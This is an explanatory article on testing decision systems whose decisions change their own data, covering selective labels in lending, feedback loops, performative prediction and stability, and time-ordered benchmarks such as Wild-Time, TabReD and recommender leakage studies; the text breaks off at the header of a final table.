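# Benchmarks for decision systems that change the conditions they are tested under

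## What does an ordinary test set miss once a system makes decisions?

A decision system is software whose output selects or strongly shapes an action that affects people or the world. Lenders use such systems to approve loans, social networks to rank posts, hospitals to flag patients at risk, and carmakers to steer cars. A system's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. The policy usually relies on a model that estimates something about the current case, such as the chance that an applicant will default. Developers fit this model to past cases.

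Developers usually test a decision system on past cases. This works well for software that reads handwritten digits, because the software's output doesn't change which digit was written. It works less well for loans, because the lender's decision affects the outcome and whether anyone sees it. If the lender refuses a loan, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid it, and if the lender grants it on hard terms, those terms may cause a default. Researchers have therefore proposed other tests, which use cases in time order, logged decisions, simulators or live users.

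### The static split

An ordinary test uses a static split, one fixed division of collected data into training and test parts. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes this as the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. Developers may do whatever they like with the training part, and their models then compete on the test part.

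A lender might have records of 50,000 past loans, each showing what it knew about the borrower at the time (income, debts, earlier payments) and whether the borrower repaid. The lender uses 40,000 records, picked at random, as training data to fit a score that estimates each person's risk of default, then checks the score on the other 10,000. If the borrowers with high scores did default more often, the lender starts using the score to approve everyone whose estimated risk falls below a cutoff.

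That check gives an average loss, which is the mean penalty ℓ(f(x), y) that the model f incurs over cases (x, y) from some distribution P, where x is a person's features and y is their outcome. An average over 10,000 old loans is a good guide to the next 10,000 applications if those applications also come from P and P doesn't change once f starts making decisions. A lender can't count on either condition. Supervised learning, which fits models to labelled examples, assumes a fixed distribution, as Fybish and Susnjak note in *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2025).

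### What moves after the score goes live

An ordinary test set can miss changes in the economy. In *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, Tan (2026) trained credit scores on mortgages from a boom and tested them on mortgages from the crisis that followed. The loans came from Fannie Mae, an American company that buys mortgages from banks, and the default rate differed about sevenfold between the two periods. A test set drawn at random from the boom loans would have contained no crisis loans, however large it was. The meaning of a label can also change. Tan warns that forbearance, which let borrowers pause payments during the pandemic, distorted the default records of loans from 2020 and 2021.

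The lender's own decisions also change who can repay. Fybish and Susnjak describe a bank whose model rates an applicant as high-risk. The bank therefore charges a higher interest rate, and the extra cost pushes the applicant into the default the model predicted. The prediction would then look correct in the bank's records. The old test data cannot reveal this problem because its borrowers paid rates set under an earlier policy.

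A lender's test set also leaves out people who never apply for credit. Fortune (2025) reported that in the New York Fed's February 2025 survey, 8.5% of respondents had needed credit but had not applied because they expected a refusal, the highest share since the survey began in 2013. By June 2026, according to the New York Fed's *SCE Credit Access Survey* (2026), application rates had risen to their highest level since October 2021, and the overall rejection rate had fallen to 16.1% from 23.1% a year earlier. The surveys show that the pool of applicants can change considerably within a year and a half, but they cannot separate people's reactions to lenders from changes in their need for money.

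Those who do apply may change their behaviour to suit the rule. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) mentions applicants who open several credit lines to improve the figures a lender looks at, which makes them no more able to repay. Once enough people do this, a feature that used to indicate a reliable borrower indicates only that the applicant knows what lenders look for.

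Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it meets in use. It can be divided by cause. Outside shift, such as shift caused by a recession, would have happened without the system. Self-caused shift comes from the system's own decisions or from people's response to them, as when higher interest rates lead to more defaults. Fybish and Susnjak call these exogenous and endogenous shift. The same shift can be either kind, depending on how large a system one considers. The American housing crash was an outside shift for a single small lender, but it was partly self-caused for the mortgage industry as a whole, because the industry's lending had helped push house prices up.

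The distinction between outside and self-caused shift matters for testing because an outside shift is the same whichever model is deployed. A lender can compare two credit scores on loans from a later recession, since the borrowers are the same for both. When the shift is self-caused, the later borrowers depend on which score the lender used, so there is no common set of cases on which to compare the scores. Real records mix the two kinds of shift. If defaults jump six months after launch, the cause may be a downturn, the lender's new rates, or both, and the repayment data alone will rarely settle which.

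### The applicants nobody lent to

The lender's 50,000 records cover only people who got a loan, so they leave out rejected applicants from the first day, before anything has shifted. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term "selective labels" for outcomes that exist only for some decisions. In its bail example, a court finds out whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases the defendant.

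D'Amour encountered this problem as a graduate student while consulting for a company that made very small loans (*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, 2025). Human loan officers had decided the past applications, and the company wanted to know how a machine learning system would have done in their place. The comparisons it could make depended on which loan officers had approved which applicants.

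| | New system would approve | New system would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Officers approved | Repayment on record, so the company can check the new system's decision | Repayment on record, so the company can check whether the applicant did default |
| Officers refused | No loan and no repayment record, so nobody can check | No record either, but both decisions agree, so the comparison does not suffer |

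Old records are thus enough to test a stricter system easily but not a more generous one, which is a problem for a lender that hopes to find good borrowers among the people it has been turning away. D'Amour, commenting on work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, shows how much uncertainty comes from the lower-left cell, the applicants whom the officers refused and the new system would approve. A loan to someone who defaults counts as a loss of 1, and refusing someone who would have repaid counts as a loss of ℓ. For each applicant in that cell, the new system does worse than the officers by 1 if the applicant would have defaulted, and better by ℓ if the applicant would have repaid. Without further assumptions, the records can therefore only place the difference between the two systems within a range whose width is (1 + ℓ) times the share of applicants in the cell. If that share is 10% and ℓ is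 1, the range is 20 percentage points wide, which is larger than most improvements a lender could hope for.

Loan officers may have acted on impressions they never wrote down, so a refused applicant and an approved one with identical records can carry different risks. Estimates of the refused applicants' missing outcomes can therefore be wrong if they assume that these applicants resemble approved ones with similar features.

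Data on how approved applicants differ from applicants as a whole is rare, because collecting it requires a lender to give money to people it would normally refuse. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses such data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo had approved 39,579 applications in the ordinary way and another 1,967 at random. A loan counted as bad if the customer fell behind for at least three months in a row. By that measure, 39% of the ordinary approvals and 66% of the random ones were bad. A test set of ordinary approvals would therefore have greatly understated the risk of lending to all applicants.

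Kozodoi and colleagues also simulated a lender that approves applicants by score, observes repayment only for those it approves, retrains, and repeats this for 500 rounds. A test on previously approved applicants put the share of bad loans the score would let through at about 1.4%, while a test on a representative sample of applicants put it at about 21%. The simulation suggests that, for a selective lender, the ordinary test can be wrong by a factor of fifteen even when every calculation in it is correct. The exact figures come from an artificial population, and the gap narrows as the lender approves a larger share of applicants.

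### Five ways for a decision to come back

A feedback loop is a chain in which a system's decisions alter the data on which it later decides or is retrained. Pagan and colleagues drew up a classification by following a case through the stages of a decision: a person turns up from the population, has certain real characteristics, shows some of them as measurable features, and eventually produces an outcome, which may enter the data for the next model. A decision can act back on any of these stages, which gives five loops. In lending they look like this:

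- Sampling loop (who turns up): after many refusals in one district, fewer people there apply.
- Individual loop (what the person is really like): a loan for a van lets a courier earn more and makes the next loan safer.
- Feature loop (what the records show about the person): repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score, and defaulting lowers it.
- Outcome loop (what happens in the case itself): a high interest rate makes default more likely.
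- ML model loop (which cases reach the next round of training): the lender retrains only on people it approved.

A higher interest rate that causes a default closes an outcome loop only if the lender uses that default again, for instance in retraining. If every applicant's repayment record entered the training data regardless of the lender's decision, the dataset would grow but there would be no ML model loop. Pagan and colleagues also identify "adversarial" versions, in which people react strategically. Paying off debts to qualify changes an applicant's actual finances, whereas opening extra credit lines changes only the credit record. They concede that the literature often blurs this distinction, and a lender who sees only the record would struggle to draw it.

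Several loops can run at once, and Pagan and colleagues use lending as an example where all five may. A single expensive loan could set off all five if the interest rate pushes the borrower into default, the default damages the borrower's finances and credit score, the lender trains its next model on the case, and the borrower's friends decide not to apply.

Feedback loops can do harm or good. In a small simulation of a content platform with 1,000 users, Pagan and colleagues found that a sampling loop shrank one group from 504 users to 89 over 10,000 steps. In another run, the platform initially underestimated one group's interest in an item, and a feature loop corrected the error using the users' clicks. Both results follow from rules the researchers chose (in the first, newcomers joined each group in proportion to its current size), so they show what loops can do but not how often they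 do it. A measurement at the start would not have predicted either outcome. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, makes the same criticism of fairness audits, many of which examine a model's outputs at a single moment and so overlook small biases that later grow.

### Where a benchmark of real-world shifts had to stop

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known benchmark for distribution shift. It contains ten datasets, with tasks that include finding tumours in tissue slides and identifying animals in photographs from automatic cameras. Each hospital or camera is a domain d with its own distribution P_d, and the mix of domains differs between training and testing. In the tumour task, for example, the training slides come from some hospitals and the test slides from another.

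On all ten WILDS datasets, models trained in the standard way did substantially worse on the shifted test data. But Koh and colleagues included only datasets that showed such a drop, so WILDS cannot be used to estimate how often shift lowers performance. They left out a driving dataset on which changes in weather, time and place made little difference to the task they tried. In online reviews, they found only modest drops for many of the shifts they examined over time and product category.

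WILDS also leaves out feedback. It covers only settings where "the data distribution is independent of the model", which excludes recommender systems, decision systems and fraud detection when the data respond to the model. WILDS describes such shifts as an important area of ongoing work. A fixed dataset could hardly include them, because it contains one outcome per case, recorded before the model under test existed. Models' scores are comparable because every model receives the same cases and answers. If the answers should depend on the model, each model needs a different test set, which a downloadable dataset cannot provide.

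Could a larger or cleverer dataset get round this? Schmitt (2026), in *Algometrics*, proves that it cannot, at least as long as the data come from a time when nobody took the action in question. Schmitt writes about financial markets, but the argument carries over to the lender. Suppose the lender has always charged everyone the same rate and now plans to add a surcharge A that depends on the score. Let a borrower's eventual loss to the lender be

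Y = μ(H) + βA + ε

where μ(H) is what the borrower's history H would lead one to expect, β is the effect of each unit of surcharge, and ε is noise with variance σ². In the old records A is zero for everyone, so β multiplies zero and every value of β fits the data equally well. After launch, the expected squared error of a forecast f(H) is the average of (f(H) − μ(H) − βA)², plus σ², and that does depend on β. Ten million more old loans would not help, since A is zero in those as well. What would help is variation in the action, for example a surcharge that the lender sets at random for some borrowers.

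Schmitt also shows that the ranking of two models can reverse when people act on their forecasts. Suppose the true signal is H, a bold forecaster predicts H, and a cautious one predicts a quarter of H. On passive data, the bold forecaster has the lower error, σ² against σ² + 0.56. Then suppose people act on the forecasts, as traders do when they crowd into the same position, and each unit of forecast pushes the outcome one unit the other way. The bold forecaster's error becomes

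σ² + 1 and the cautious one's σ² + 0.25. A leaderboard built on the passive data would rank the wrong model first, which matters because most people use leaderboards to pick a model. The example is stylised, and the order changes only if each unit of forecast pushes the outcome by more than 0.6 units.

Some static tests are still useful. Schmitt also shows that the gap between the old error and the error after launch is at most the size of the system's actions multiplied by the sensitivity of outcomes to them, up to a constant that depends on the loss. A lender with a few hundred customers will hardly alter who applies for credit in its city. But its small size doesn't limit the effect of its interest rates, because a surcharge burdens the borrower who pays it regardless of how many other borrowers there are.

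A better test of the lender's score would need to include economic conditions unlike those of the training years and at least some outcomes for people the present policy refuses. It would also need to specify how repayment, applications and applicants' behaviour respond to each policy being compared, based on either measurements or openly stated assumptions. The mathematical study of such responses is called performative prediction. The test would need to run for several rounds, with retraining in between, because in the first year the lender applies a new score to applicants and records that the old policy shaped.

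## How can a system's effect on its own data be written down?

Economists debated forecasts that change their own outcomes long before machine learning existed. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the debate to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that nobody could forecast an economy reliably because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that some forecast will still come true after publication if the outcome changes without sudden jumps as the forecast changes. Suppose a pollster announces a candidate's share of the vote and voters react. If announcing 0% would produce a share above 0%, and announcing 100% would produce a share below 100%, then there must be some share in between that the pollster could announce and the candidate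 would receive.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to machine learning, where a model makes a prediction for each person and people respond to it.

### A distribution for every model

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training sets, and let z be a case, meaning a person's features together with the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed distribution P of an ordinary test with a distribution map D. For each θ, the map gives the distribution D(θ) of the cases that appear once the lender puts that model to use. A model's average loss on its own distribution is its performative risk:

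PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Because θ appears in both the loss and the distribution, changing the model changes both the predictions and the cases.

The map doesn't specify a mechanism, so it covers the borrower who defaults because of a high interest rate, the applicant who opens extra credit lines, and the neighbour who stops applying. But in the basic version, a given model always produces the same distribution, whenever the lender deploys it and whatever the lender used before. The framework also has no term for a world without any model, so it can't define the effect of introducing one, as *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out.

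### Three loan sizes and a reversed ranking

An example with a single parameter shows how much the second θ matters. A lender offers every small business a loan of the same size θ. Let z measure how well a business is doing, which the lender can observe before lending anything. The lender earns θz, and lending costs it θ²/2, so its loss is

ℓ(z; θ) = −θz + θ²/2

and a negative loss is a profit. Before any lending the mean of z is 1. Loans help businesses grow, so after the lender deploys θ the mean becomes 1 + 0.25θ. The table gives the average loss of three loan sizes on data from four different periods.

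| Loan size θ | Before deployment (mean 1) | While the lender offers 1 (mean 1.25) | While the lender offers 4/3 (mean 1.33) | While the lender offers 2 (mean 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | −0.75 | −0.83 | −1.00 |
| 4/3 | −0.44 | −0.78 | −0.89 | −1.11 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.50 | −0.67 | −1.00 |

On the data from before deployment, the loan of 1 ranks first and the loan of 2 ranks last. Deployment reverses this ranking because each loan size produces its own distribution, with losses of −0.75 for 1, −0.89 for 4/3 and −1.00 for 2.

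Newer data would not correct the ranking, because the loan of 2 does not rank first in any column of the table. Even in the column from the period when the lender offered it, 4/3 appears to do better. A benchmark that gives every entrant the same file compares them within one column, but the lender needs the three numbers on the diagonal. To get those numbers, someone has to deploy each model or know how people would respond to it.

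### Stable models and optimal models

A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss of all models on the distribution it produces. In symbols, θ_PS is stable if it minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] over θ when z comes from D(θ_PS). In the loan example, the best loan size for data with mean m is m, so a stable loan size satisfies θ = 1 + 0.25θ, which gives θ = 4/3.

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. For the lender,

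PR(θ) = −θ(1 + 0.25θ) + θ²/2 = −θ + 0.25θ²

which is lowest at θ = 2.

A lender that checks its decisions against its own records will struggle to move from a loan of 4/3 to a loan of 2. While it offers 4/3, its data have a mean of 4/3, and on those data a loan of 2 scores worse (−0.67, against −0.89 for 4/3, where lower is better), so every audit would support the present policy. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason. Anyone can check stability by collecting current data, retraining, and seeing whether the model changes, but checking optimality requires knowing what data other models would have produced.

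A lender could also make the reverse mistake. If it started at the optimum of 2, it would find that 1.5 fits its current data better, with a loss of −1.13 against −1.00. But if it switched to 1.5, businesses would shrink a little in response and its actual loss would be −0.94, so the switch would cost it money.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide performative risk into learning, the model's loss on the present distribution, and steering, the change in that loss when the distribution moves. Measured from the data before deployment, the loan of 1 has a learning term of −0.50 and a steering term of −0.25. The loan of 2 has a learning term of 0 and a steering term of −1.00.

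How much the lender gains by steering depends on the loss, in a way that no fixed file can show. The lender's loss equals half the squared error, (z − θ)²/2, minus z²/2. In a fixed file, z²/2 is the same for every θ, so the lender's loss and the squared error rank all loan sizes identically. After deployment, the rankings differ because larger loans raise z. If the lender's loss were squared error alone and the spread of z stayed constant, a loan size of 4/3 would be both stable and optimal.

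Even a pure accuracy measure can reward steering. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin whose bias moves towards the forecast. Suppose the coin would land heads 70% of the time, but its chance of heads rises by a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The stable forecast is then 75%, and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. The forecast with the lowest squared error is 83%, although the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. The exaggerated forecast scores better because it pushes the coin closer to certainty, which makes it easier to predict. A benchmark that scored performative risk would rank the exaggerated forecast above the stable one, and its designers would have to decide whether they want that.

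### When retraining settles down

Developers usually respond to distribution shift by retraining on recent data. Perdomo and colleagues study an idealised form of this, repeated risk minimisation, in which each new model minimises the loss on the distribution that the previous model produced:

θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ_t)

The lender in the example would offer 1, then 1.25, then 1.3125, then about 1.328. Each round leaves the offer a quarter as far from 4/3 as before.

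Whether this process settles depends on three quantities. The sensitivity ε limits how far the distribution moves when the model changes: the distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. (The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one would have to shift probability to turn one into the other.) The strong convexity γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

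ε < γ/β

The proof bounds how much one round of retraining can change the distance between two models. The distributions the models produce differ by at most ε times that distance, and the best models for those distributions differ by at most β/γ times the difference between the distributions. Each round therefore multiplies the gap between the models by at most εβ/γ. If this number is below 1, the gap shrinks towards zero with repeated retraining. In the loan example, β and γ are both 1 and ε is 0.25, which gives the factor of a quarter. If the mean were 1 + 1.2θ, ε would be 1.2 and the lender's offers would grow without limit, starting with 1, 2.2 and 3.64.

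Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the three conditions is missing. In their simplest example, the outcome jumps from 1 to 0 when the model's prediction reaches one half, so with retraining the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever. A navigation app that sends all drivers to whichever road was empty last time would behave in much the same way.

A model whose parameters stop changing under retraining is close to stable, but it may still perform poorly. Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. If the lender never offers more than 3, this bound is 1.5, and the actual gap between the stable loan of 4/3 and the optimal loan of 2 is 0.67. The bound becomes too loose to help when the data respond more strongly to the model. If the mean were 1 +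 0.75θ, retraining would still converge, to a loan of 4 with a loss of −8, while a loan of 10 would have a loss of −35.

Real data also move for outside reasons. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write the two kinds of shift into one formula:

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t)D(θ) + α_t P_t

P_t is a distribution that can change over time regardless of what the lender does, and α_t is its share of the data in period t. The convergence condition becomes easier to meet because only the share 1 − α_t responds to the model, but the stable model now moves as P_t moves. Lee and Zrnic therefore score a retraining method by its regret, which is the gap between the method's performative risk and that of the period's stable model, summed over all periods. In their credit experiment, a large α_t helped retraining when P_t stayed fixed and hurt it when P_t jumped at random, a difference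 that a score from one period could not have shown.

Lee and Zrnic also analyse moving towards the optimum by deploying two slightly different models, each to half of the population, and comparing the results. If a lender at 4/3 offered 0.1 more to half of its customers and 0.1 less to the rest, its losses would be about −0.92 and −0.85 respectively, provided each half responded only to its own offer. The lender would learn that larger loans reduce its loss, which its ordinary records contradict.

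### People who respond slowly

Drivers react to a new route within hours, but borrowers may take years to learn what a lender rewards. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the response depend on the past. In place of D(θ) they use a transition map, which takes the previous distribution d_{t−1} and the current model θ_t and returns the next distribution:

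d_t = Tr(d_{t−1}; θ_t)

In one version, a fixed share of the population adjusts to the current model in each round. In the loan example, suppose half of the remaining adjustment happens each year. After one year, the loan of 2 has a loss of −0.50 and ranks last, behind 1 (−0.63) and 4/3 (−0.67). After two years it ranks second, and after three it ranks first with −0.88. Choosing by the results of a one-year pilot would therefore have ruled out the loan size that is best in the long run.

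Brown and colleagues define a model's long-run loss as its loss on the distribution that the population eventually reaches if the lender never changes the model. A model and a distribution form a stable pair if the model leaves the distribution unchanged and is the best model for it. Retraining converges to such a pair if ε(1 + β/γ) < 1, where ε now also limits how strongly the next distribution depends on the previous one. This condition is stricter than the one for populations without memory. When β and γ are equal, ε must be below 0.5 instead of 1, and Brown and colleagues give an example in which retraining fails when ε is above 0.5.

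Long-run results can also hide earlier differences between groups. Brown and colleagues simulated loan applicants in three groups that learned of each new model at different speeds. All three groups ended up with the same share of favourable predictions, but over the first ten rounds the fastest group received 2.37% more of them than the slowest. Retraining only every third round, so that everyone could catch up, reduced the difference only slightly, to 2.09%.

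Brown and colleagues concede that, in practice, nobody has a clear way to verify that a fixed transition map exists, let alone measure its sensitivity. They recommend reading their guarantees as conditional, meaning that ordinary retraining is sensible if the world does not react too strongly.

### Experiments with an assumed response

The same "if" applies to most experiments in this field. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research since 2020, reports that only a small part of it includes real-world experiments. An ordinary experiment needs a training set and a test set, but one on performative prediction needs a whole distribution map. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of nobody who has collected a map by deploying a series of models and recording what followed. Such a record would cover only the models that someone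 had tried, and it would apply to only one type of model, since the parameters of another type mean something else. Collecting it could also be very expensive or unethical.

Researchers mostly use semi-synthetic data, which combine a real, static dataset with a formula for how people respond. The most common choice of dataset is GiveMeSomeCredit, a set of credit histories from a public competition. Perdomo and colleagues used records of 18,357 people from it. They assumed that applicants could alter three of the ten features (the share of available credit in use, the number of open credit lines and the number of property loans). Each applicant would shift these features by −εθ, in the direction that lowers the predicted risk. Retraining converged within a few rounds for small ε and diverged for large ε. Because the researchers set ε themselves, the experiment confirms the theory but doesn't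 show whether retraining would converge for a real lender.

The formula also leaves out defaults caused by high interest rates, although Perdomo and colleagues open their paper with that example. In their simulation, applicants' features change but their repayment does not, so a method could do well on this test and still be useless against such defaults.

Later work often keeps the approach but changes the formula. Lee and Zrnic take 30,000 credit card customers, fit a normal distribution to their features and let applicants shift the features they can change by 0.1 times the model's weights. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe another design in which rejected applicants copy some feature values from other people at random, which avoids creating implausible applicants. Some studies use no real data. In some of the experiments in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative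 Prediction* (2026), the "true" response is a straight line plus a quadratic term whose size the researchers choose.

If the assumed response is correct, the old data become informative again. Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, show how to estimate a model's loss after deployment from data collected before it, given a known rule for how predictions change outcomes. For the lender, one such rule is that flagging an applicant as high-risk raises the chance of default from p to (1 − a)p + a. If 30% of the flagged people in the old records defaulted and a is 0.2, then 44% of them would default after deployment, and the flags would look more accurate because they caused some of the defaults. Kirev and colleagues also prove that no method can learn reliably from the old data if the response can be anything at all. Schmitt's result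 about surcharges that no lender had yet charged is consistent with this.

In the loan example, the ranking depends on the assumed response. Suppose that large loans overburden small businesses, so that the mean of z after deployment is 1 − 0.25θ. The data from before deployment are the same, with a mean of 1. But the losses after deployment are now −0.25 for the loan of 1, zero for 4/3 and 1.00 for 2, so the static ranking is correct. A researcher who had only the data from before deployment could report either ranking, depending on whether they assumed that larger loans raise or lower the mean of z.

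Many published comparisons therefore test an assumption as much as a method. When one algorithm beats another on semi-synthetic credit data, the applicants' responses follow a formula the researchers chose, and a different formula might change the ranking. The risk of a misleading result is greatest when the method and the test share the same assumption. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a method that fits a simple response formula to observed data and then finds the best model for that formula. In their experiments it converged much faster than repeated gradient-based retraining, but it relies on having the right family of formulas, which a real lender could not take for granted. A failure is easier to interpret, because a method that fails when people respond by a simple, known rule is unlikely to work for real borrowers.

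The special case in which predictions change outcomes but not features is easier to study, because logged predictions can sometimes reveal the effect. Kehrenberg and colleagues point to two such studies with real data, one of them on Wisconsin's public schools, but both mainly had other aims and neither dataset is public. Some newer simulators, such as *Simulating Eutopia* (2026), also let borrowers' wealth evolve. Kehrenberg and colleagues report a clear shortage of standard benchmarks. They would like at least one standard dataset for each level of access to the distribution map, from only drawing samples after deploying a model to having the response formula itself.

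## What do tests that follow the order of time show?

Hardly anyone has recorded how a population responds to a series of different models, but dated records are easy to find. A lender records when it made each loan, and a music service records when each user played each song. Developers can use the dates to imitate deployment by fitting a model to earlier cases and scoring it on later ones. Such a test can show how a model performs during a recession or after a change in fashion, but not how people would have responded to the model.

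### From one cut-off date to one case at a time

The simplest test of this kind uses a single cut-off date. A lender with records from 2016 to 2025 might fit its score to the loans it made before 2022 and test it on the rest. The result can depend heavily on the date. A cut-off at the start of 2020 would put loans made during the pandemic in the test data, while a cut-off in 2022 would put them in the training data.

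Sliding windows make the result less dependent on one date. The lender trains on loans from 2016 to 2018 and tests on those from 2019, then moves both windows forward a year and repeats until the last year of records. This gives seven yearly scores instead of one. The lender also has to choose the length of the training window, since a longer window holds more loans but also older ones.

The strictest version is prequential evaluation, whose name joins "predictive" and "sequential". The model predicts the outcome of one case, the tester notes the loss, and only then does the model learn from the answer and move to the next case. After n cases the score is

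(1/n) Σ ℓ(f_{t−1}(x_t), y_t)

where f_{t−1} is the model as it stood after the first t − 1 cases. Every case is first a test and then a lesson, so the score covers the way the developer updates the model as well as the model itself. For loans, the tester must also respect delays. If a loan from January 2024 needs a year to count as repaid or defaulted, a model that makes predictions in February 2024 can't have learned from it.

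Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, defined standard scores for a single cut-off and for a test that moves through time. With a single cut-off, let R_t be the model's score in test period t, with n test periods in all. Then

Avg = (1/n) Σ R_t  and  Worst = the smallest R_t

Each period counts equally, however many cases it contains. In the moving version, developers update the model in every period t and test it on the next K periods. If R_{t,j} is the score in period j of the model from period t, and t now runs over n periods of training, then

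Avg_stream = (1/nK) Σ_t Σ_j R_{t,j}  and  Worst_stream = (1/n) Σ_t (the smallest R_{t,j})

with j running from t + 1 to t + K. The second score is an average of bad periods, so a single disastrous year can partly disappear in it.

The method with the best average score may not have the best score in its worst period. In one Wild-Time task, models predict which patients will die in hospital, and the score is the chance (in per cent) that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. With a single cut-off, the method CORAL had the best average, 78.0, but its worst-period score was 64.8, slightly below the 65.8 of standard training. Another method, GroupDRO, averaged 76.9 but scored 71.4 in its worst period, so a hospital that wants to avoid a bad year would choose it over CORAL.

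### How much accuracy models lost in Wild-Time

Wild-Time was an early attempt to measure gradual change across several fields at once. Its five datasets contain school yearbook portraits, satellite images, hospital records, news headlines and the titles of research papers. Yao and colleagues compared 13 training methods on them and reported that scores fell by an average of 20% from the training years to later years. In their results for standard training with a single cut-off, the mean drop is smaller, at 11.5 points, or about 15% of the original scores. The drops range from 4.0 points for satellite images to 18.5 for the portraits.

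None of the 13 methods closed the gap or consistently beat standard training. Some were designed to learn features that stay useful over time, and others kept training on the newest data. The second approach raised accuracy on paper titles from 45.9% to 50.3% but lowered it on satellite images from 54.1% to 44.3%.

Like WILDS, Wild-Time contains only datasets on which performance fell, so it can't show how often a model's performance falls over time. Even on these datasets, accuracy did not always fall steadily as the model aged. Models trained on the portraits from before 1970 to tell boys from girls were more accurate on those from the early 1990s than on those from the early 1980s. A lender that tested its model only on the first few years after the training cut-off could therefore underestimate the model's later accuracy as well as overestimate it.

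### When the split changes the ranking

Lenders and hospitals mostly keep tabular data, with one row per case. Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024), in *TabReD*, examined 100 tabular datasets from existing benchmarks. They found 53 that had no serious defects and had probably drifted over time, but only 15 of those had the timestamps needed to test in time order. They therefore assembled eight industrial datasets with dates, including one of 1.5 million loans with 696 features each.

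To isolate the effect of the split, Rubachev and colleagues divided each dataset in three ways by time, using a sliding window, and in three ways at random, with parts of the same size. They then compared four models over 15 runs. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, lost some or all of its lead over neural networks on six of the eight datasets when the test data came from later dates. They suspect that XGBoost had benefited from leaks in the random splits. If a random split puts house sales from the same week in both parts, a model can learn that week's price level from the training part and apply it to the test part, whereas a real forecaster would not know next month's price level.

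TabR, a model that predicts each case by looking up similar past ones, also did better with random splits, where it beat a plain neural network at predicting restaurants' cooking times and whether customers would accept insurance offers. On TabReD's standard split by time, it did slightly worse than the network on both tasks.

A follow-up study complicates the advice to split all data by time. Developers use a validation set, separate from the training and test data, to choose settings and decide when to stop training. TabReD takes this set from the last stretch before the cut-off, so the model never trains on that newest data. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, kept the test set in the future and changed only how they divided the earlier data into training and validation sets. Dividing it at random improved test results by an average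 of 2.17% across eleven models.

Cai and Ye traced the gain to two causes by studying three of the models closely. Training right up to the cut-off was worth 1.62% on average. Placing the validation data about as far from the training data as the test data would be was worth another 0.59%. They therefore propose training on the newest data and validating on the oldest, which makes sense if the data drift at a steady rate. This gained 2.18%, much the same as dividing at random, but the spread between repeated runs grew by only 17% instead of 154%. (XGBoost and a similar tree-based model account for most of the 154%.)

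Models that look up past cases, like TabR, gained most from the random division, so their poor results on TabReD came from the choice of validation set as well as from drift. The comparisons don't justify a random test set, because they all used future data for the final score.

### How recommender tests leak the future

A test of a recommender system can keep each user's events in order and still train the system on data from after the event it has to predict. In leave-one-out testing, researchers hold back each user's last interaction, such as the last film the user rated, and train on everything else. If one user's last interaction dates from 2012 and another's from 2019, the training data for the first user's test include seven years of other people's later behaviour.

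*A Critical Study on Data Leakage in Recommender System Offline Evaluation* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2021) explains the leak with three users. A and B have rated many of the same items, and so have B and C, but C rated only items released after A's last visit. A recommender that learns from all the histories at once will treat A and C as similar, because both resemble B. It may then recommend to A an item that did not exist at the time of that visit.

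This happened in practice with all four well-known models that Ji and colleagues tested on ten years of data about films, local businesses, music and electronics. Adding more future data to the training set sometimes raised a model's accuracy and sometimes lowered it, and the ranking of the models changed unpredictably. To address this, Ji and colleagues propose a "timeline scheme", close to prequential evaluation, in which the recommender learns from interactions as they occur and makes predictions on request.

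Leave-one-out testing remained the norm. *Time to Split* (Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 75 papers from 2022 to 2024 on recommenders that predict a user's next item from the sequence of earlier ones. Of these papers, 77.3% used leave-one-out and only 6.7% combined next-item prediction with one cut-off date for all users. A paper's description of its split may not be enough to tell how the data were divided. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 517 papers and warns that papers can use similar labels for different experimental conditions.

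To find out how much the choice matters, Gusak and colleagues trained three models with 320 combinations of settings and scored them on eight datasets. In their most realistic test, the models predict each user's items after a single cut-off date, one at a time, using everything the user did before each item. This takes many predictions per user, so they also tried tests that need less computation and measured how closely the rankings from each matched those from the realistic test. The table gives the average correlations for a score that rewards placing the right item near the top of a list of ten.

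| What the test asks the model to predict | Kendall correlation | Spearman correlation |
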